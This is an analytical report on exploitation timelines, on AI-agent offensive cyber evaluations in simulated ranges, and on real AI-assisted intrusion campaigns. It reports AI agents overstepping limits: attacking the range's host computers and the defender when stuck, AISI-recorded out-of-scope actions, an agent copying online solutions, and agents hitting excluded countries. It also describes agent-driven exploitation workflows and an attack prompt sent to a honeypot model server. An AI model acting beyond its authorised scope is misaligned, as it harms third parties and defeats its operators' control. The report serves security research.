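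React2Shell is a flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, that lets an outsider run code on the server. React's developers announced it on 3 December 2025. In *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks on two blocks of 511 and 124 unused addresses. Their system accepts connections to these addresses so that visitors send their first message, which may contain an exploit.

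The researchers saw no React2Shell exploits at either site before the announcement, then a rapid rise. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws on 8 December, five days after disclosure. Attacks elsewhere could have begun well before the first one reached these blocks, because 635 addresses are a tiny sample and many attackers avoid networks without real services. For Log4Shell, an even more widespread flaw from 2021, Singh and colleagues cite studies that found exploitation across the internet within hours.

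Attackers reach a new machine much sooner when they are already scanning the internet for targets. Darktrace's *Securing AI* reports that attackers exploited a cloud machine with the React2Shell flaw less than 120 seconds after it went online. This is a single case from a company that sells security software, and the machine may have inherited an address that attackers were already visiting, since cloud providers reuse addresses. But in April, traffic from the network with the 21 addresses also reached GreyNoise's newly added sensors almost immediately. GreyNoise infers that the scanners find newly reachable machines within minutes.

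Averages over many flaws are much harder to trust. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) collected public evidence on 3,758 exploited flaws. Where the evidence of exploitation came after disclosure, the median gap was 298 days, which seems very long given how quickly React2Shell was attacked. The difference comes mostly from how exploitation was dated. For 2,401 of the flaws, the earliest evidence was the day an organisation added the flaw to its catalogue, and only 875 were first detected by a honeypot or similar sensor. The paper excludes days when a catalogue added many old flaws at once, but an ordinary listing can also come long after the first attack.

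GreyNoise quotes a very different figure from Mandiant, whose *M-Trends 2026* puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days. A mean can be negative because attacks on a zero-day begin before disclosure. For example, if attackers start using two flaws 30 days before disclosure and a third flaw 39 days after it, the mean is

(−30 − 30 + 39) ÷ 3 = −7 days.

The owner of a machine with the third flaw still had more than a month to install the fix. Neither the 298-day figure nor the minus-seven-day figure is a good guide to how long a particular owner has.

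Scanning can also increase before a flaw is disclosed. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* counted 104 surges of traffic aimed at the products of 18 network equipment makers over 103 days. After 68 of the surges, the same maker disclosed a flaw, a median of 11 days later. GreyNoise says statistical tests ruled out coincidence. But it matched surges to flaws only by maker, so a surge may have been unrelated to the flaw that followed, and the 68 surges share only 33 flaws. Cybersecurity Dive points out that GreyNoise sells this kind of warning.

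Attacks also continue long after a flaw becomes public. TrendAI ran honeypots imitating Langflow from May 2025 to July 2026 and recorded 1,180 attempts to exploit one part of Langflow, or two to three a day on average.

### The AI agent that contacted a honeypot

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI model server. Someone sent it the complete instructions for an attack agent, apparently expecting a real model to carry them out. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes instructions to look for targets across the internet, break into websites through common software, steal data and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human, and the owner of the hijacked server would have paid for the computing.

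Attackers can use an open model server against other people even if it gives them no foothold in its owner's network. According to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026), the company Zenity detected three operators taking over exposed model servers between March and May, and one of them aimed an attack tool at a working French auction site.

The Symantec honeypot did not run any of the agent's tools (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The instructions therefore show only what someone wanted the agent to do, and the 100,000 steps are an upper limit it may never have approached. Nobody outside the operation knows whether a real model would have obeyed, or how many of its attacks would have worked.

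The honeypot also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for open AI servers, trying stolen access keys or searching for configuration files. As far as the published accounts show, only a few were related to the captured agent. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'*, Symantec does not say how many attackers were behind the requests or how many victims there were.

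### What AI adds to scanning

AI agents can add little to the speed of scanning, and until recently they seem to have been a tiny part of the traffic. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) ran SSH honeypots for about three months and recorded 8,130,731 attacks, eight of which looked like the work of AI agents. According to *Hunting for AI Hackers*, they had listed the honeypots on Shodan and Censys to attract more visitors. The count is old for such a fast-moving field, and their method relied partly on hidden instructions that newer models are better at ignoring. Pasquini and colleagues have since built honeypots that identify the attacking model with about 90% accuracy among 15 candidates, but they tested these on their own agents and so have no new count of AI attackers on the internet.

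Attackers have begun using agents to break into the machines they find. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found a group of agents that compared web applications before and after a patch, worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it without a human. Developing exploits faster helps an attacker most when owners patch quickly. Suppose an agent has an exploit ready one day after disclosure and a human needs seven. With the 67-day half-life estimated for the Cisco firewalls, 99% of the devices would still be unpatched after one day and 93% after seven, so the agent gains little. With the 13-day half-life suggested by the September 2026 NetScaler scan, the figures are 95% and 69%.

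AI agents may have a larger effect on flaws that attackers have so far ignored. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had 418,263 published flaws in their database and evidence of exploitation for fewer than 1% of them. Some of the rest are useless to an attacker and others have probably been exploited without anyone recording it, but many may not have been worth a skilled person's time. If agents make exploits easy to write, abandoned devices with obscure flaws become more attractive targets, and scan engines already list many such devices.

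Many easily produced exploits still don't work. Help Net Security reports that hundreds of non-functional exploits appeared online after PHP's developers patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, and that security staff had to check each one. An attacker would have to check them too, but an agent could do that automatically by trying them on thousands of exposed servers.

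## Experiments on cyber ranges: where the agent starts and what it is told

Researchers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks, to find out whether an AI agent's attack would work and what the agent would do next. In most of these experiments, they tell the agent at least which address or network to attack.

### Why designers start the agent inside

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, at first relied on capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent connects to a deliberately vulnerable server and has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A computer can check the answer immediately, which helps because AISI often has little time to test a model before its release. Ghanem (2025) noted in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these tasks have few machines, which can usually all see one another, so a quick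 port scan reveals everything. He added that the tasks rarely include false trails or anyone watching for intruders. AISI therefore began building ranges with several operating systems and firewalls between machines.

Capture-the-flag tasks have also become too easy. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a set of challenges that people had struggled with in 2025 even with a chatbot and eight hours. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In one case a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, so it started further along than the researchers had presumably intended.

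After Ghanem's talk, someone asked whether AISI's ranges included tricking users into giving up their passwords. He answered that the ranges start just after the attacker has gained initial access. There are many ways to get that access, he said, and the institute wants to know whether an agent can then find its way around the network and gain more. Starting inside is also practical, because testers would learn nothing about the later steps from an agent that failed to break in.

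Ghanem's reason applies better to the internet as a whole than to any one organisation, because an organisation with an up-to-date gateway and wary staff may leave an agent no usable way in.

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) divide an attack into reconnaissance, breaking in through a website, spreading through the internal network, and reporting. They test the middle two stages because they consider them the most critical. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used two professional exercises in which the network already contains traces of an earlier intruder, and note that military exercises often simulate a network after a breach.

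### Starting on the company's network

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The reconnaissance does not include finding the company on the internet. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack begins "at the point of initial network access". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that the agent starts without credentials and must steal some along the way. This is roughly the position of an attacker who can already send traffic into the engineering firm's office but cannot log in to any machine there.

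In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in three of ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten runs, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. (An earlier account, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, gives two of ten for GPT-5.5.)

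Ten runs are too few to measure small differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of six successes to three or larger in the newer one's favour would appear by chance about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower, AISI's range with simulated industrial equipment, gives better evidence of progress. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of that range and never finished, while the newer version finished three of ten runs.

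Models that anyone can download are some months behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model that AISI had tested, got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. AISI estimates that one full-length attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19 but did not get as far. At these prices, an attacker with footholds in many networks could try an agent on each.

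AISI says the ranges "lack security features that are often present, such as active defenders and defensive tooling", and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks "where access to a network has been gained", but it "cannot say for sure" how the model would perform against well-defended networks.

### Starting with only an address

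AgentCyberRange, from Fudan University in China, has two sets of tasks, and in both the agent begins outside. For the web tasks, the researchers installed 15 real web applications containing 110 known flaws: 56 were already public, 18 were previously undisclosed, and the researchers planted the other 36. The agent gets the address of one application and up to 150 steps to find as many flaws as it can. It has to prove each one, for example by reading a secret value from the database.

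In each network task, the agent attacks one of eight simulated company networks, which have 156 machines in total. It first has to break into an entry machine from outside, then use that machine to reach the others in the network. Liu and colleagues call these tasks "post-exploitation", which is misleading because the term usually means what an attacker does after breaking in. The agent leaves a marker file on each machine it controls, and a program checks for these files.

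The network prompt gives the agent more than "only the entry address". The published example lists two web addresses and tells the agent to "identify the exploitable one", so the agent knows that one of them can be exploited. The prompt also warns about decoys, explains that the agent can reach the deeper machines only through a compromised one, and names tools for relaying traffic. The agent has 500 steps.

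The researchers then repeated both sets of tasks with hints. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best throughout. The table shows its average over three attempts.

| Information given | Web tasks | Network tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Address only | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Also the pages that contain flaws (web) or a map of the network (network) | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Also the type of each flaw (web) or specific flaws and other weaknesses (network) | 33.0% | 46.3% |

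#### Why 16.1% and 31.7% measure different things

The two columns look as if agents are worse at getting in than at spreading once inside, but they have different units. The web score is the share of all 110 flaws that the agent found, averaged over three attempts:

53 ÷ (110 × 3) = 16.1%.

The percentage of flaws found is a poor guide to how many websites the agent could break into. An agent that found one flaw in each of the 15 applications would score 13.6%. It would be far more dangerous than an agent that found all 16 flaws in a blogging program called Mogu-Blog and none anywhere else, which would score 14.5%. GPT-5.5's findings were fairly spread out, with 31 different flaws in 12 of the 15 applications over three attempts.

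Many of those flaws would not give an attacker a foothold anyway. Only about 22 of the 110 are types that commonly let an attacker run code on the server directly, such as command injection or malicious file upload. Others, such as cross-site scripting (14 flaws), typically need a victim to open a page.

The network score measures how far the agent got through the simulated companies. The percentages fit a total of 41 machines, close to the 43 that Liu and colleagues place on the intended attack paths, so 31.7% would be 13 machines. The machines sit behind one another, so an agent that fails at the entrance scores nothing in that network, while one working password may open several machines in a row. The network tasks already include a break-in, so multiplying 16.1% by 31.7% would not give the chance of a complete attack.

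The web score also leaves out some real successes. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw that may let an attacker take over a server running ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. The flaw was not on the researchers' list, so it did not count.

#### What the hints reveal

On the web tasks, almost all of the improvement came from naming the vulnerable pages. Also giving the type of each flaw hardly helped. GPT-5.5 mostly had trouble finding the vulnerable pages. It detected 35% of the flaws that were two interactions (such as clicks or form submissions) from the front page, but 11% of those that were six away.

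Telling agents what the weaknesses were helped them on the network tasks, but giving them a map of the network made almost no difference. Of the 156 machines, 113 were decoys or supporting services with no part in the attack path, and agents wasted many steps on them. Agents also tended to miss useful information on machines they had already taken over. In one network, agents broke into a company wiki but did not search it properly for the passwords that would have opened the next system.

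Results varied a lot between attempts. In one run GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made exploit against a message server and failed, and in another it wrote its own and got in. Its score on the network tasks rises from 31.7% to 43.9% when a machine counts as taken if any of three attempts succeeds. Attackers can usually try again, so the higher figure may be closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve if nobody notices the first attempt.

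#### Similar starts in other ranges

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also give their agent the address or subnet of the entry point, but no map or passwords for the target. The agent controls its own attack computer and has a connection to the simulated network. Using Claude Opus 4.6, it captured 14 of 27 flags in Dante, a commercial training lab with 15 machines. A run that captured 19 flags was discarded because the agent had looked up other people's solutions online. In MHBench, an open-source set of eight networks, it captured 67 of 164 flags with an hour for each network.

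The professional exercises came from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies them to armed forces and governments and employs some of the co-authors. The agent started on a separate network segment and was given the target's outward-facing addresses. In the first exercise, a corporate network, it gained control of 11 of the 13 machines it found in just over four hours. It exploited no software flaws, relying on default and reused passwords and ordinary administration tools. A version scan would not have shown these weaknesses.

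### What changes when someone is defending

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reran some of the same networks with AI agents as defenders. Without a defender, the attacker captured all six flags in a small MHBench network and 20 of 30 in a larger one. It captured none in either network when a defender ran on every machine, or when a single defender had administrator rights over all of them.

Those zeros are less impressive than they look because, in the larger network, the defenders set firewalls to refuse all connections by default, which left every server unreachable. A real company could not do business that way. A defender on just one machine in that network made little difference, and the attacker still captured 18 to 21 flags.

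The professional exercises are more informative because their networks are closer to real ones. The defender had full documentation, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. In the corporate network, the attacker took 12 hours instead of four and compromised six machines instead of 11, but it still gained control of the whole Windows domain. The defender had changed the domain's passwords but left the monitoring system on its factory login, which the attacker used to read one of the new passwords in the monitoring records.

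The second exercise simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker eventually took over 16 machines when there was no defender, and none when it faced a defender running the same model. But the undefended attack lasted about 48 hours over several sessions, while the researchers stopped the defended one after less than seven hours. In an undefended session of just over four hours, the attacker had taken over only three machines. So the defender probably helped, but by less than the difference between 16 and zero suggests.

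A third run of that exercise, with a much weaker model defending, also ended with no machines compromised, even though the defender had put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the target's. The researchers attribute the result mainly to protections in place from the start, including strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. The attacker also sent 21 phishing emails, but the exercise had no users to open them.

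Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, describes its own scenarios in *CyScenarioBench*. They include simulated employees who respond to deceptive messages with varying caution, and monitoring tools that react to what the attacker does. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents and keeps them private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. In its description, Irregular doesn't say where the agent starts. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also from Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, solved seven of 11 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. In separate short tasks, the model succeeded 98% of the time at attacking simulated networks but 56% of the time at avoiding security tools.

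AgentCyberRange includes antivirus software in some networks, and in selected ones an AI defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. When antivirus software deleted an agent's web shell, the agent could alter the code and get back in. But agents kept setting off honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs. The attacker that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested also made a lot of noise, although they had instructed it to be stealthy.

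### A real network with a student's account

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a test on a real organisation. AI agents and ten paid professionals looked for flaws in about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets of a large university's computer science networks. Anyone on the internet could reach seven of the subnets, and the other five required the university's VPN.

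Each participant, human or AI, worked from the same kind of rented cloud computer and received the list of subnets in scope. Each professional also received an account with a student's permissions, which an outside attacker would normally have to steal, for example by phishing a student. The test therefore mixes an outside attack on the seven public subnets with an attack that starts after an account has been stolen.

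The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 reports were valid. The ranking depends partly on the scoring, which gives more points for severe flaws and technically difficult exploits, and one professional with 13 valid findings ranked below ARTEMIS. The models behind ARTEMIS date from mid-2025 and are well behind those in the later range tests. A version of ARTEMIS that used only GPT-5 also made 11 reports, but just six were valid. Claude Code refused the task, and another agent stalled during reconnaissance and found nothing.

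The agents faced real defences, as the university scans for vulnerabilities monthly, enforces patching, and requires intrusion detection on its more sensitive systems. But a member of the IT department watched the logs during the runs to catch problems, so the staff knew about the test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how soon they would have noticed and locked out a genuine intruder.

### The starting positions side by side

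For the ranges with defenders, the result column gives the undefended figure first.

| Test | Where the agent starts | Information given | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | On the company network | No credentials | None | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, a newer version 6 of 10 |
| AgentCyberRange, web | Outside one web application | Its address, then hints | None described | 16.1% of flaws found, 33.0% with hints |
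| AgentCyberRange, networks | Outside, facing the entry machines | Their addresses, that one is exploitable, then hints | Decoys; antivirus or an AI defender in some | 31.7% progress, 46.3% with hints |
| Dante | Connected to the lab by VPN | The entry subnet | None | 14 of 27 flags |
| MHBench | Attack computer on the virtual network | The entry address or subnet | None, then AI defenders | 67 of 164 flags; 0 in two networks under the strongest defence |
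| CYBER RANGES, corporate | Separate segment | Outward-facing addresses | None, then an AI defender | 11 of 13 machines, then 6 |
| CYBER RANGES, two organisations | Separate segment | Outward-facing addresses | None, then an AI defender | 16 machines, then 0 |
| CyScenarioBench | Not stated | Not stated | Monitoring tools that react | GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios |
| RAND's capture-the-flag tasks | Not stated | Little guidance | None | All solved in under an hour |
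| University network | Cloud computer, with VPN and student-level access | The 12 subnets in scope | The university's own, with IT staff aware | 9 valid findings, second overall |

Only The Last Ones clearly places the agent on the internal network without requiring it to break in first. The AgentCyberRange network tasks and the CYBER RANGES exercises test initial access, but only at an entrance the designers chose.

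### What a granted entry point removes

An agent told to attack the engineering firm, and given only its name, has to work out which addresses belong to the firm and which of those are still in use before it reaches the point where AgentCyberRange begins. An agent free to choose its victim has to pick from thousands of possible targets, with little idea which are worth the effort.

None of the tests includes all of this work. On the university network, the agents had to find out which of 8,000 machines mattered, but the researchers had told them which subnets belonged to the university. The professional who came first in that test had done a good deal of reconnaissance on the public side before receiving a computer, and Lin and colleagues say this sped up that participant's work.

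Finding addresses and discarding stale ones are probably minor obstacles for a capable agent. Stale records are common on the scan engines, but the Delft researchers could recheck a long list of records in minutes. A range that leaves out this step shortens the agent's job a little but doesn't make it much easier.

Whether the agent is guaranteed a way in matters much more. Every application in the AgentCyberRange web tasks contains at least three flaws, and every network has an entry machine that an agent can break into. The university offered no such guarantee, but its 8,000 machines almost certainly included a way in, and all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw. A firm with a single gateway may have no exploitable flaw, so an agent could make no mistakes and still fail to get in.

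Irregular's FrontierCyber tasks come closer to that situation. The agent has to reach a goal, such as running code, on current commercial software or hardware with its normal protections, and Irregular plants no flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 tasks (about 10%). When the agent fails, nobody can tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none to find. Some of the successes still began with a form of access. One flaw in a database server requires a read-only account, and one in several mobile phones requires the owner to install a malicious app. In a third case, the agent broke out of a restricted environment where it was already running code, helped by a fix the developers had published 55 minutes before the test began.

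Because a way in is guaranteed, the agent also never has to decide when to give up. AgentCyberRange tells it to use as much of its 500-step budget as possible, which is sensible when a solution exists. An attacker working through a list of companies would do better to abandon most of them early, and these experiments do not measure how well an agent judges when to do so.

Ranges also close off some routes that real attackers can use. An agent stuck at the entrance cannot buy a stolen password or move on to another company, and in most of these tests it has no employees to deceive. It is also not allowed to attack systems outside the permitted network, although some agents try. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attacker got stuck, it attacked the computers running the range and the defender's machine until the researchers changed its instructions. OpenAI describes an AISI exercise from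 July 2026 in which the prompt named the networks in scope, yet AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. A range's designers have to treat this behaviour as a violation, but in an attack on the engineering firm it might take the agent to the firm's IT supplier, and from there into the office.

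## Real campaigns and incidents in which AI went in from outside

In 2026 several security companies published detailed accounts of attackers who used AI to break into organisations from the internet. These attackers had no guarantee of a way in, so the accounts give some idea of how often a real target has one. Most accounts clearly report the number of successes, but the number of attempts is often missing or incomplete, and separating what the AI did from what the attacker did takes some care.

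### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, or perhaps a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the method. The attacker scanned the internet for the firewalls' management pages on four ports and tried commonly reused passwords. A correct guess was enough if the owner had not required a second login factor. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls.

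The attacker copied each firewall's configuration file, which holds staff VPN passwords in recoverable form and a map of the internal network. The attacker could then log in to the office network as an employee.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote tools and attack plans. The other helped when the attacker got stuck inside a particular network, and in one case the attacker gave it a complete map of a victim's internal network and working passwords. A person ran the tools, and struggled whenever conditions differed from the AI's plan. AWS does not describe an AI agent choosing a target or logging in to a firewall by itself.

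AWS concludes that AI let an attacker with modest skills work at a scale that would once have needed a larger team. That seems right for the later steps, which involved sorting hundreds of configuration files and planning attacks on unfamiliar networks. It is less convincing for the first step, trying lists of passwords, because attackers were doing that across the whole internet long before they had language models.

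The attacker's notes list many failures, because owners had patched their services or closed the necessary ports, or because the flaw did not affect their version of the operating system. The attacker then usually moved on to an easier victim. At least some of these failures happened after the attacker was inside, so they are poor evidence of how many firewalls withstood the first guess.

AWS did not publish the number of firewalls the attacker tried, so the share with guessable passwords is unknown. The number of victim organisations is also uncertain, because some owned several of the 600 compromised firewalls. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AWS published its account on 20 February, two days after the last intrusion it describes, so AWS may not have seen how the break-ins ended. The attacker had been targeting backup servers, which attackers often do before deploying ransomware.

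### An agent that chose its own targets

A case from July 2026 comes closer to an agent that starts outside with no hint about where to look. Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking operator who ran DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model use a computer's command line. The operator sent the agent instructions over Telegram and had written it a procedure for searching FOFA. Unit 42 recovered the operator's first task from one session, on 7 May, but no later instructions.

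The agent first downloaded a public exploit for Langflow and found 84 servers to try through FOFA. Unit 42 says one of them ran a vulnerable version. But the flaw can be exploited only if the owner has switched on automatic login or made a workflow public, and this owner had done neither. The agent noted that probably none of the 84 were exploitable and looked for a more common product.

It used FOFA to count the servers of ten product families, then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for popular new exploits. It chose one for n8n because the exploit was popular and the flaw had the maximum severity rating of 10. FOFA listed 647,017 n8n servers worldwide, of which 25,209 were in China. Censys found n8n on only 113,926 hosts in July. The gap is roughly what the Censys staff's 2024 tests of FOFA would predict, since they found that 20% of its records were live and 65% were not duplicates:

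647,017 × 0.20 × 0.65 ≈ 84,000.

The agent's list was therefore probably full of dead records, and most of the servers it contacted did not answer. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese addresses, checked the version on roughly 40 and found three vulnerable. The exploit also needs a web form that lets someone upload a file without logging in. One of the three servers had forms, but every form required a login. The agent then scanned the 50 or so remaining addresses without finding a public form, and the recovered record ends there. The agent had chosen its target badly, because neither an exploit's popularity nor a flaw's severity shows how many servers have the setting the exploit needs.

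Finding nothing in 100 addresses does not mean there was nothing to find. If 3% of the listed servers had been exploitable, a random sample of 100 would have contained none about 5% of the time:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048.

So the share is unlikely to be much above 3%, but 3% of the Chinese list would still be about 750 servers. Unit 42 suspects the agent tested only a sample to save on computing costs, and an agent that tested more servers might have got into one.

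Unit 42 writes that the attack narrowly failed, because targets with weaker default settings would have been susceptible. That seems generous, since the Langflow server and the n8n servers were vulnerable but not exploitable, as many machines in the Delft tests of Shodan probably were. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual work in minutes, which is hard to reconcile with 100 sampled addresses and 40 version checks.

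#### The attacks the operator made by hand

The same operator did better without the agent. Using FOFA and ordinary scripts, the operator exploited the flaw that Citrix disclosed in March to read memory from three organisations' NetScaler appliances, and ran commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo, a data analysis program. The operator also tried to attack nine Apache Tomcat servers and three VPN endpoints, but Unit 42 could not confirm that any of these attempts succeeded.

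That makes 14 confirmed successes. Unit 42 counts over 460 targets, including those attacked manually as well as by the agent. This gives a success rate of about 3%, but the true rate could be higher or lower because the operator had deleted a file listing an unknown number of other hosts. The three NetScaler cases may not have led to a foothold. The operator searched the stolen data for login cookies, which Unit 42 thinks shows an intent to hijack sessions, but it does not report that any hijacking worked.

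The operator's 14 successes are weak evidence that a person attacks better than an agent, because the operator used different flaws and put in more effort. For example, the operator worked on one target, a government body in Malaysia, over several days.

Retellings of this case tend to credit the agent with the manual attacks. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes an autonomous campaign against 460 targets in which the AI agent obtained authentication cookies from three systems. The AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database entry, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), describes DeepSeek as helping to "autonomously scan, exploit, and compromise" infrastructure. In UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the operator sends one instruction and walks away, but Unit 42 claims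 only that it could not recover any further instructions.

### PaperCut: from advisory to 440 servers

PaperCut makes print-management software for organisations, many of them schools and universities. On 27 August 2026 the company warned that someone was breaking into customers' servers, and the next day it released emergency fixes. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026), the attacker had combined two previously unknown flaws to run code without logging in. A PaperCut server is a valuable foothold because on Windows the software has full control of its machine by default, and the machine usually belongs to the organisation's domain.

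Four days after the warning, a second campaign began, this time with AI. GreyNoise reconstructed its timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads PaperCut's advisory and both patched and unpatched versions |
| 15:18 | First list of suspected vulnerable servers |
| 16:09 | A new tool flags 462 potentially vulnerable servers |
| 18:39 | First code run on a victim's server, in Australia |
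| 21:00 | Control of that victim's whole Windows domain |
| 1 September, 08:30 | AI agents launch the wider campaign |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded intrusion |

The agents were hundreds of copies of OpenAI's Codex program running a DeepSeek model. They had worked out the flaws by comparing the patched and unpatched software, and practised on a small network that the attacker had set up.

The attacker waited four days to begin, then went from an empty workspace to the first victim in less than four hours, so a faster agent would have saved very little time. Owners had already had three days to install the fix, but many could not. The security company Huntress found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 installations it tracks ran version 23 or older, which had no patch at the time, so their owners had to upgrade to a newer version first.

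#### How many servers the attacker tried

GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, but does not say how many the attacker tried to compromise. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* partly answers that question. Blackpoint, which monitors customers' networks for intrusions, traced one PaperCut attack to a server with an open directory of the attacker's files. GreyNoise names the same server address, and SC Media also treats the two investigations as one campaign.

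The attacker's longest list had 4,107 addresses. Some came from the scan engine Netlas, but the files do not show where most of them came from. Scripts removed servers that did not answer, did not run PaperCut or were in countries the attacker wanted to avoid. The first full run, on 1 September, had 517 targets.

A file from the same day sorts 291 failures by cause. If all of them came from that run, 226 targets were left, which is close to the 223 or so intrusions that GreyNoise had counted by that evening. The success rate would then be

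226 ÷ 517 ≈ 44%.

In another 60 of the failures, the attack ran a command on the server before a later step went wrong, so the attacker may have got code running on as many as 55%. The 440 compromised servers equal about 11% of the 4,107 addresses on the list, although some of those servers were not on it. In 161 of the remaining failures, the whole attack ran without producing the expected output, and in 56 the server refused a change to its settings. Some of these servers were probably patched, but Blackpoint does not say.

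#### What the agents added

At its fastest, the attacker entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The total reached 78 in the first hour and had passed 223 by 23:12, an average of about 15 an hour since the launch. The burst at the start came from a queue of servers that the tools had already checked. Blackpoint describes the runner that attacked up to 200 targets at once as ordinary automation, which would run just as fast without a language model.

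The model mattered more when something went wrong. At one point the attack tools interfered with one another because they all tried to use the same port. The cause was recorded in the project's notes, and the code was changed to give each target its own port. A later fix let the tools reach servers that answered only on encrypted connections, which led to eight more completed attacks. The agents also made mistakes. At one point the software counted a success whenever it found a certain phrase, even though that phrase was in the command it had just sent.

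The attacker collected credentials on 280 of the 440 servers and deeper Windows secrets on 147, but became domain administrator, with control of the whole domain, at only 12 organisations. At a high school in the United States, this took seven minutes from first access. The attacker left many other victims alone for days, so it could probably have taken over more than 12. A web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach a server, stopped at least one attack.

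#### What the person did

GreyNoise calls the campaign AI-orchestrated, while Blackpoint writes that it "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". These descriptions differ partly in emphasis. After about 80 minutes, the software stopped and prompted the attacker for permission to continue. Notes that the assistant kept between sessions mention a "user" who interrupted a long scan. According to Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA*, the attacker still set the goals and limits and decided what to do with each victim.

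One limit was a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's victim table includes 20 servers in eight of them. GreyNoise presents this as agents deviating from their orders, though it does not know why they did. Timing or location errors could also explain it. The tools had tested servers in Africa before the attacker applied the list that day, and they located targets with a free country database that may have contained errors. Blackpoint found a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers, so the operator may have noticed the problem and corrected it.

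### The server with exploit_agent on it

In November 2026, Google described exploit_agent, a framework whose agents it had found turning patches into exploits. The framework was on a server that its operator had left open, along with data stolen from victims and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells. One script removed web shells left by other attackers.

Google observed the software, the stolen data and comments in Russian. The comments suggest that the operator speaks Russian, and data about the victims suggests an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google gives no number of victims and, more importantly, does not establish that an exploit written by the framework led to the theft. The operator could have guessed a password instead, since the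 server also had scripts for that.

Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee has described the discovery in stronger terms. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, she calls it the first example Google has identified of an attacker using language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it to gain unauthorised access to organisations. She may know more than Google has published. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* cautions that Google has not shown that every exploit succeeded or that every stage of each intrusion was autonomous.

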